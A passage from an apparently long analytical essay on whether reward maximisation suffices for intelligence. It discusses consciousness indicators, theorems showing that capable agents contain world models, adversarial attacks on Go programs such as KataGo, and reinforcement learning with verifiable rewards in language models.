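If the second premise were true, there could be no science of consciousness. Steve Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, points out in *Unconscious by default* (Fleming, 2026) that the field has advanced by comparing conscious with unconscious processing in people. For example, an experimenter can flash a word so briefly that people see it on only some trials, then compare their brain activity when they see it with their brain activity when they miss it. Fleming names three functions that such work has linked to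 consciousness: agency, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and global availability (many processes in the brain being able to use the same information at once). Researchers can look for each of these functions in a machine.

This evidence comes from people who can report what they saw, so applying it to machines is a long extrapolation. That weakens the evidence, but the premise is that there is no evidence.

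Pelczar goes much further. He argues that, by natural law, experience depends only on how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs. One of his arguments adapts Chalmers's "dancing qualia" thought experiment. Suppose a surgeon gives you a spare circuit that has the same inputs and outputs as part of your brain, but makes tomatoes look blue. As she switches between the two circuits, the tomato you're looking at seems to change colour, yet you say and do exactly what you would have done anyway. It seems absurd that you wouldn't notice the change, so the two circuits must produce the same experience. This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, since perhaps people can undergo changes they can't notice. If Pelczar is right, a machine with a person's inputs and outputs has a person's experiences, even if it uses a lookup table. A definition of intelligence that requires consciousness would then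 always classify such a machine the same way as a behavioural definition.

### Weighing indicators

Researchers can also weigh evidence without choosing a theory. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, and others are informal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Each stance treats some of 20 general features, such as attention or self-modelling, as evidence. Under these features are 206 more specific indicators, and experts estimate how likely a system is to have each one.

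Every system starts with a 1/6 probability of being conscious, or odds of 1 to 5. The indicators change the probability of the features, which change the probability of consciousness under each stance. The strength of each link depends partly on how much more common a feature is in conscious systems than in others. Before other adjustments, a feature that is 8 times as common would turn odds of 1 to 5 into 8 to 5, or about 62 per cent. The overall probability is an average across the stances, weighted by how plausible experts find them.

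Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence was against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, but not decisively. It lowered the median probability that the models were conscious from about 17 per cent to 8 per cent. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens, and it counted much more heavily against ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, than against the language models. Under some stances on consciousness, the evidence favoured the view that the language models were conscious.

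The 8 per cent figure depends heavily on the starting probability. Treated as a single piece of evidence, the whole result cut the odds by a factor of about 2.3, so someone who began at 50 per cent would end at about 30. The expert data are also limited, since only six of the 16 surveys on language models were complete.

One of the 20 features is intelligence, and one of its indicators is performance on a set of abstract visual puzzles. This indicator makes sense only if intelligence is defined by behaviour. Someone who thinks intelligence requires experience would have to know whether the system was conscious before crediting it with intelligence.

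*From cacophony to hierarchy*, published in September 2026, instead arranges theories by how finely they describe a system. Legg and Hutter, whose own score leaves consciousness out, are among its authors. The coarsest level is behaviour. The finer levels are the computations, the physical causes inside the hardware, the organism's efforts to keep itself alive, and its interaction with its environment. A user sets the weight of each level and enters which indicators a system has, and the paper's model calculates a probability.

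| System | Equal weights | Mostly behaviour and computation | Mostly organism and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, optimist's reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic's reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The optimist thinks current language models have most of the indicators for behaviour and computation. The sceptic thinks they pass only the tests that training on human text prepared them for. The framework uses these figures to show how much the assumptions matter, not as measurements.

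The fly scores well because we can learn more about the coarser levels from evidence about fine detail than the other way round. Similarly, we can work out from the code of the two adding programs what answers they will give, but we can't tell from the answers which code produced them.

Neither method refutes the second premise. Both assume links between what a system is like and what it experiences, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* explicitly sets aside views on which such links can't be discovered. But evidence can still inform how much weight to give behaviour. People with complete locked-in syndrome are conscious but can't move at all, which is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

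### Does intelligence require experience?

The first premise is easier to reject. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, separate intelligence from consciousness and argue that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious however intelligent it becomes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes the same division as one between doing and being. A system might solve hard problems without experiencing anything, while a person in drugged bliss might have intense experiences but do nothing clever. If intelligence is a matter of doing, we can test the claim that reward is enough without knowing what an agent feels.

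Fleming agrees that intelligence and consciousness differ but thinks Seth and colleagues define intelligence too broadly. He quotes them as including anything that involves "doing, or performing functions". On that definition, anything a psychologist could measure in an AI system would be evidence of intelligence, never of consciousness. Fleming would reserve "intelligence" for problem-solving and decision-making, and treat metacognition and the other functions linked to consciousness as separate and also measurable. He also thinks it arbitrary to suspect that consciousness depends on biology without asking whether planning or imagination does too.

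His criticism of Seth and colleagues' first argument seems right, though they also argue from theories in which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Fleming's division would also be more useful for testing the reward claim, because a researcher could find out whether training by reward produces problem-solving alone or metacognition as well.

The best case for the first premise starts with the claim that only something that thinks can think intelligently. A book of chess openings isn't clever, even though it contains clever moves, because it doesn't think. The rest of the case comes from Tim Crane, a philosopher at Central European University. In Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), he accepts Arnold's summary of his view, that having a mind partly means being an organism with a point of view, perhaps with a single consciousness. Hundreds of thousands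 of people may be prompting one language model at once. If a single person produced all of its answers, we would suspect some sort of breakdown.

That objection may be about the wrong thing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports Chalmers's argument that people talk to one running instance of a language model rather than to the model itself, and that the instance could be much more coherent. A robot squirrel with one body and one stream of observations would avoid the problem of many conversations. It still wouldn't be an organism, so Crane's case against it would depend entirely on the requirement that it be one.

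Crane doesn't think intelligence has a hidden nature for scientists to discover. He compares calling someone intelligent to calling them moral or rational, which is a judgement about how well they think or act. Someone can be poor at logic but very good at understanding people, and he denies that any single scale could rank people, machines and bacteria. If he is right, Legg and Hutter's score measures something other than intelligence, and there is no general question of how intelligence arises. But he accepts that questions about particular cognitive capacities are real, so Silver and colleagues could still ask which of their seven abilities serve reward.

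A definition can be correct even if it is hard to test whether anything meets it. For example, a lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false. If nobody could find out what speakers believed, we could not identify any lies, but the definition would still be correct. So the untestability argument alone can't show that Jefferson was wrong about intelligence, but it does give researchers a reason to study something else, or to use another word for what they can study.

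### The reward claim on a theory of consciousness

Someone who thinks intelligence requires conscious experience, and who accepts a theory of experience, can restate the reward claim to say that maximising reward is enough to produce both the abilities and whatever the theory identifies with experience. On a theory that ties consciousness to how far a system integrates information, for example, maximising reward would have to produce the abilities and enough integration for consciousness.

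One measure of integration is synergy, the information that several parts carry together but not separately. For example, you have to see both of two tossed coins to know whether they match. In people, a group of brain regions with high synergy loses some of its ability to integrate information under anaesthesia. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for a similar group of components in language models by recording the components' activity as the models answered questions, and found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers. In a model whose training they could follow, the core was absent at first and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the components harmed performance in mathematics more than adding it to a random quarter.

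They then trained a small mathematics model further, changing only half of its components at a time. With reinforcement learning, training the more synergistic half improved its scores significantly more than training the less synergistic half or a random half. With supervised learning, in which the model copies worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to suggest that synergistic representations need reinforcement to "unlock" them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* goes further, describing reinforcement learning as strengthening the core. But the experiment compared scores in mathematics, and higher scores don't show that the core grew. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues watched the core emerge in a model that was learning to predict text, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary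 for it to emerge, though this doesn't settle whether reward is sufficient.

To answer this question, a researcher could train simulated squirrels from scratch by reward alone and measure their synergy as they learn. The restated claim would be supported if, under many different rewards, synergy rose with the amount of food the squirrels collected, and if damaging the synergistic parts made them collect less. Finding that squirrels with no more synergy than an untrained network collected as much food as any others would count against the claim. Someone who rejected the theory could accept all these results and still deny that they had anything to do with experience.

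Other theories would let us evaluate the reward claim before training an agent. On some versions of Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes inside the hardware, and an ordinary computer has the wrong structure whatever program it runs. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If intelligence requires experience and either view is correct, the reward claim is false for any agent that runs on an ordinary computer. A living squirrel might be intelligent, but a perfect simulation of it on such a computer would not be, even if it found food equally well.

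## Theorems on what competent behaviour implies about the inside

An agent's mechanism is easier to study than its experience, and we can sometimes study it without looking inside the agent. Several theorems show that any agent that performs well enough on enough tasks must carry certain information about its environment, whatever the agent is made of. Silver and colleagues infer an agent's abilities from its success, and these theorems prove part of that inference.

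### The good regulator

The best-known early result is the "good regulator theorem". In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it controls. Engineers had previously treated building a model as one option among many.

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than its title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that it shows only that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that never chooses at random. Conant and Ashby count that policy as the model, even if it takes the same action in every state. For example, if a house is so cold that the heating should always be on, a switch stuck at "on" would count as a model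 of the house.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader version. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as observations arrive. But the observer imposes this interpretation from outside, and the beliefs may be trivial. Like Sutton's 2016 definition of a goal, the result concerns how we may describe a system, so an engineer couldn't use it to work out what she would find inside the stuck switch.

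### What counts as a capable agent

Richens and colleagues ask for a model of the environment that estimates, for every state, action and next state, the probability P that the action leads to that next state. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that the probabilities never change.

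The agent's goals consist of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can chain several sub-goals in order, and the length of the longest chain is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps that must each work, or find an engineer and report the fault.

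The policy takes the goal and the history as inputs. A failure rate, δ, limits the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible performance. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The limit applies to every goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or construction.

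An observer who knows the policy of such an agent can work out an estimate P̂ of every P, with an error no larger than this:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. Even for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of what is possible, the error is at most 0.065 at depth 1,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.015, which is more than P itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

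### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a simulated squirrel that jumps from an oak to a pine lands safely with probability 0.7. An engineer gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by making ten jumps with at most k safe landings or ten jumps with more than k. The squirrel must commit to one with its first step, going left for "at most k" or right for "more than k".

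There are 120 ways to choose which seven jumps succeed, so the chance of exactly seven safe landings is 120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 27 per cent. Adding up such chances gives the squirrel's prospects for each k.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

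A squirrel that always picks the likelier alternative goes right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. From the switch at 7, the engineer can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74, because for any other value the switch would come earlier or later. With 100 jumps, a switch at 70 would put P between 0.694 and 0.704. More jumps mean more sub-goals, so greater depth gives a more accurate model.

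The engineer learns about the forest entirely from the squirrel's first step for each k, without having to watch a jump.

A less competent squirrel makes the switch harder to interpret. With δ = 0.4, the squirrel only has to achieve 60 per cent of the best available chance. The best chance here is 62 per cent, so it needs a chance of about 37 per cent and could still choose "more than 7", which gives it 38 per cent. It might then not switch until k = 8, so the engineer would have to allow for a wider range of P.

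Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could extract a useful model from such an agent, even if it is optimal. A squirrel that wants to be in the pine at the next step will jump if jumping succeeds 70 per cent of the time and swinging 40 per cent, but it would also jump if the figures were 99 and 98 per cent, or 2 and 1. Its choice shows which action is more likely to succeed but sets no useful limit on either probability. An agent whose reward counts only the next moment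 therefore needs no world model, much as the pebble collector needs little intelligence if its reward covers only a short period.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The condition is needed because a squirrel that tossed a coin for its first step would succeed half the time whatever k was. Its shortfall would be at most one half even against a perfect policy, yet its steps would reveal nothing about whether it had a world model.

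Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the engineer asks the squirrel to choose between landing its first r jumps and missing its first jump. The probability of landing three in a row is 0.343, above the 0.3 chance of a miss, but for four in a row it is only 0.240. The squirrel therefore switches to the miss at r = 4, which puts P between 0.68 and 0.72. Four jumps here give a narrower range than ten did before.

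The theorem holds even when the agent can't see which state it is in. In a forest where every place looks the same, the squirrel couldn't recognise the oak, but after its first step left or right it can move at random. Random moves will eventually take it to the oak and make it jump as many times as the goal requires, and the goal has no deadline. Each jump still succeeds with probability 0.7, so no strategy does better. Cifuentes writes that the optimal policy "moves mostly at random" and that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. The squirrel only needs to be able to tell which alternative is more likely.

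This weakens the theorem as support for the reward claim. The squirrel does as well as any agent could on a long sequence of sub-goals, but it needs neither perception nor a plan for getting anywhere. A deadline, or a reward that shrinks with time, would penalize wandering and force the squirrel to find its way, but Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then be false.

The result also fails if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state. If every place looks the same, an agent can be optimal at such goals without knowing any of the probabilities. This exception matters for the claim that reward is enough because Silver and colleagues' equations include the reward in the observation.

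### When an agent needs memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes more progress with hidden states by having agents bet on what they would observe after certain actions. It also requires them to do well only on average, not on every goal.

For example, suppose a squirrel returns to a tree where it buried a nut and bets on whether the nut is still there. The nut is there 90 per cent of the time if no rival watched the squirrel bury it, but only 10 per cent of the time if one did. The tree looks the same in both cases. If the squirrel's internal state is also the same, it has to bet the same way in both, so when the cases are equally common it wins half its bets on average, however it bets. A squirrel that remembers whether a rival was watching can win 90 per cent. High average success therefore requires the squirrel's internal state to differ between the two cases.

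Of these results, this one is the closest to Silver and colleagues' argument about squirrels, since it infers memory from success and uses only what the squirrel can observe. It also supports their emphasis on rich environments, because an agent needs to preserve only the distinctions that its tasks depend on. For example, a squirrel in a forest without rivals could forget who had been watching without doing any worse.

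A squirrel that bets on finding a nut when the chance is 60 per cent will do the same when it is 90 per cent, so the engineer can't learn the exact probability from a simple bet. Nayebi shows that the engineer can recover it by offering a lottery with known odds as an alternative and varying the odds. Even perfect knowledge of these probabilities doesn't always settle what would have happened if the squirrel had acted differently. If digging on either side of a tree finds a nut half the time, a squirrel that dug on the left and found nothing still can't tell whether it would have found one on the right.

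Nayebi also proves that an agent must have internal variables that track any change in its circumstances that affects its best choice. Nayebi compares these variables to emotions, because they can influence many decisions at once, but does not claim that the agent would feel anything.

### World models with gaps

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose actions depend only on their current state and goal. They prove that if such an agent's policy is less than optimal, then for any limit short of total failure, some sufficiently deep goal will push its shortfall above that limit. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success depends only on that transition. In one experiment, this reduced the guaranteed upper bound on the error at depth 100 from 5.31 to 0.67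 per cent.

They also placed objects in a simulated maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when both were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when sent to a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The experiment shows that the test can find the reliable parts of a model, but not that reward produces a model, because the agent planned its routes with an explicit model built from random walks.

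To decide whether a transition passes the test, someone must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. Behaviour alone can be misleading. If the squirrel switches at k = 3, it may be a poor judge of a jump that succeeds 70 per cent of the time or a good judge of one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), which shares a co-author, Doina Precup, with "Reward is enough", limits the required model in another way. The model has to cover only actions that can achieve their intended result, such as picking up a block within reach of a robot's gripper. A robot that is good at long tasks made up of such actions must model their results, but it doesn't need to know what would happen if it grabbed at a block across the room. This seems more realistic for animals too, since a squirrel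 can do well without knowing what would happen if it tried to lift a tree.

### One reward or many goals

Most of these theorems concern agents that do well at many goals, while the reward claim concerns an agent that maximises one reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) work out what success with a single reward implies in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They imagine an observer who initially considers all possible environments of a given size equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for a reward that depends on the state.

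The policy gives her exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore reduces the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

The thermostat in the first section has four rows and two possible actions. If we treat the rows as states and its policy is optimal, the policy carries 4 bits of information about the house, one for each row, showing whether the heating should be on or off. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy carries about 46 bits, while a full world model consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. For n states and m actions, the policy carries n log₂ m bits, which is also the space needed to write it down. Maximising a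 single reward therefore guarantees some information about the environment, but that information may be no more than a list of which action to take in each state.

A single reward can cover many goals, however. An engineer could announce a different goal each time and give the agent a reward of 1 for achieving it. Richens and colleagues have proved that, with a reward like this, an agent that comes close to the maximum on deep enough goals must contain an accurate world model, at least if it can fully observe its environment. When the reward is for food or pebbles, the same inference depends on whether the environment presents enough different problems along the way, and none of these theorems shows that it does.

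### What "contain" means

*General agents need world models* is the conference title of the paper by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025). "Contain" is a little closer to the theorem than "need", which could suggest that the agent uses a model to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses its model for planning or anything else.

The theorems show that the model is recoverable from the policy. Any two agents with the same policy therefore contain the same model, even if one is a lookup table. An engineer could work out the squirrel's 0.7 from the table's rows for k = 6 and k = 7, although no row contains that number. A limit on memory would not necessarily exclude such a table, because the proof uses only a small share of all possible goals. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 values of k, the proof uses about 200,000 goals, and a cheap chip could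 store the first step for each.

Information can be recoverable from a system that doesn't represent it. A system represents information when some part of it carries the information and the system uses that part. A botanist can recover the rainfall of past summers from a tree's rings, but the tree does not use the rings to predict rain. Someone who defines intelligence by mechanism will usually want the agent to have a world model that it uses, and the theorems don't guarantee one.

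Conversely, an agent may have an accurate world model but plan so badly that its choices reveal little of it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore decodes a map of a grid from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it moves around the grid, and compares its moves with that map. An agent that misses its target may still be acting sensibly on a mistaken map, and its moves alone might not show this. But Richens and colleagues note that when researchers train a decoder, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the decoder.

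If an engineer knows that an agent meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem already guarantees that a world model can be recovered from it, so finding one adds no evidence for the reward claim. She still has to find out whether training by reward produces such agents. Under a behavioural definition, she could reward simulated squirrels for achieving some of the goals they are given, then test them on new goals. The reward claim would gain support if squirrels that earned more reward in training also did better on the new goals, and lose support if their reward kept rising while they did no better on the new goals than untrained squirrels.

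If her definition requires a represented world model, she also has to look inside. Suppose she finds a part of the squirrel that seems to store the figure 0.7, and changes it to 0.3. If the squirrel uses that part as a model of the jump, its switch should move from k = 7 to k = 3, and it should start taking the longer route along the ground when it is in a hurry. In a lookup table, she would have to change each answer separately. Under this definition, it would count against the reward claim if squirrels trained in rich environments kept earning high rewards but, like the table, had no single part she could change to alter all these choices at once.

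## Systems trained by reward, tested from outside and examined inside

No theorem shows that training by reward produces an intelligent agent, so researchers have to train agents and study the results. They have observed what trained game-playing programs and language models do, and have examined the numbers inside them.

### AlphaZero

The main example in Silver and colleagues is AlphaZero, which receives a reward of +1 or −1 only when a game ends. It learns by playing against itself, without any human games. At each move, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore how the game might continue. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions more closely match the moves the search selected, and its estimates more closely match the actual results.

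Earlier Go researchers gave each part of the game its own objective. They treated openings as sequences to memorise, good shape as pattern recognition and tactics as local search, and had great trouble combining these parts in one program. AlphaZero learned all of these parts from a single reward. It also discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. In chess, the same algorithm learned different abilities, such as keeping its king safe.

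AlphaZero plays safe because its reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose one move wins 95 per cent of the time, but only by a point, and another wins 85 per cent of the time by 20 points. The average reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the first move and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 for the second, so AlphaZero should choose the first. If engineers rewarded it for its margin of victory instead, it should usually choose the second. They could train both versions and check, since a Go player can recognise safe play without knowing the reward.

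### Programs that beat superhuman Go players

A list of what a system does well may not show what it does badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

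The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which found a better one. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

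This adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting KataGo's weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer.

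KataGo learns from more than reward. Its network also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board, and its programmers gave it some information about standard Go patterns. But the weakness doesn't seem to come from these additions. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that ring attacks also beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs. Wang and colleagues also describe an adversary, trained by another team, that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 65 per cent of games when the copy used 800 steps of search.

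### Three attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 steps.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently but was also vulnerable to ring attacks. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against the other two defences.

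| Defended program | Attack | Search steps per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | ring | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because the rules forbid it. The adversary that won 81 per cent of its games was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender.

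The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 steps. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the imperfections of programs trained like AlphaZero, and noted that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

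### A missing ability or a few bad positions?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. If so, KataGo lacks an ability that people have. Alternatively, its policy might be sound in general but wrong in a few rare positions. A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* similarly suggests that KataGo might have nearly the right concept with one or two bugs, or a "huge field of miscalibrations" that patching would never remove. Another comment, on the Alignment Forum copy of *Beyond the Board*, suggests that some of the later attacks put the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

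A behavioural test can help decide between these explanations. A researcher could generate thousands of positions with rings that vary in size, location and the stones inside them, then test whether KataGo identifies which rings are in danger. If it judged nearly all of them correctly and failed only on a few odd shapes, it would have the ability, with some gaps. If it succeeded only on shapes close to those in its training, it would have memorised examples without learning the general rule.

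The arms race is the closest so far to such a test, and its results favour the explanation that the ability is missing. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95 per cent of the time when it used enough search. The next adversary then changed the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it, and usually started winning again. People found these variations no harder to defend against. Still, more search helps KataGo judge rings correctly, so it doesn't lack the ability completely.

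Whether this counts against the reward claim depends on the environment in which KataGo earned its reward. Suppose a ring decides one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo misjudges every one. Learning to judge rings would then raise its share of wins by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Against the adversary, KataGo loses most games because of the same weakness. It had trained against copies of itself, which almost never attacked rings, so it had little need for this ability in training. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that agents can often succeed with a completely wrong model of the parts of the world that don't matter to their success.

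But the arms race did demand the ability to judge rings. Adversaries that attacked rings played in 18 per cent of the defender's training games, round after round. Silver and colleagues write that abilities an environment repeatedly demands "must ultimately be produced in the agent's behaviour". After nine rounds, the defender still couldn't judge rings reliably. This is some evidence against their conjecture about trial and error, although "ultimately" allows for the ability to appear after more rounds.

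### Rewarding language models for correct answers

Unlike an agent that plays Go, which faces one kind of problem, a language model can attempt almost any problem that people can write down. Since 2024, companies have trained language models with rewards for correct answers. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

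In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward, so this version of the method leaves the model unchanged.

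The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. Its engineers started with a "base model", which had only learned to predict text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. They rewarded it for giving correct answers and following a simple output format. The company reported that the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. The model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check and correct its own work.

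A model that learns to check its work without being rewarded for doing so looks like excellent evidence for the claim that reward is enough. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 per cent of the time, and half of the model's attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.55, and sound attempts average 0.35 above it while flawed ones average 0.35 below. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

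DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, and the same training method worked poorly on a smaller model. When Wen and colleagues did a similar training run, their model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### One attempt or many

A score for single attempts doesn't show whether the model has learned to solve new problems or become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, separated these by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

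pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. Training by reward raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers it on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 16 per cent and the trained model 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can still solve only A.

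Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

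They also found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. The base model was quite likely to produce the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from their base models and did not go beyond them. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

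In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give figures showing where the lead changes. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.7% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
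| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

The trained model is ahead with up to four attempts and behind with eight or more. Both columns describe behaviour, so a behavioural definition of intelligence doesn't determine which model is more intelligent unless it specifies how many attempts count.

The first row matters most for the reward claim. The training reward is for a single attempt, and the average reward is exactly the pass@1 score, so reward training raised the score it was supposed to raise. An agent that has to act once, like a squirrel jumping between trees, gains nothing from a correct answer on its 200th attempt, but a mathematician with a program that checks proofs can use that answer. An engineer who wants an agent for such work should reward success over many attempts.

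The pass@256 scores are evidence about where the ability came from. If the base model could already solve the problem, reward made the ability more reliable but did not create it.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

One reply is that a program allowed many attempts can succeed by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each attempt, but with 1,024 attempts it would solve about 64 per cent of the problems.

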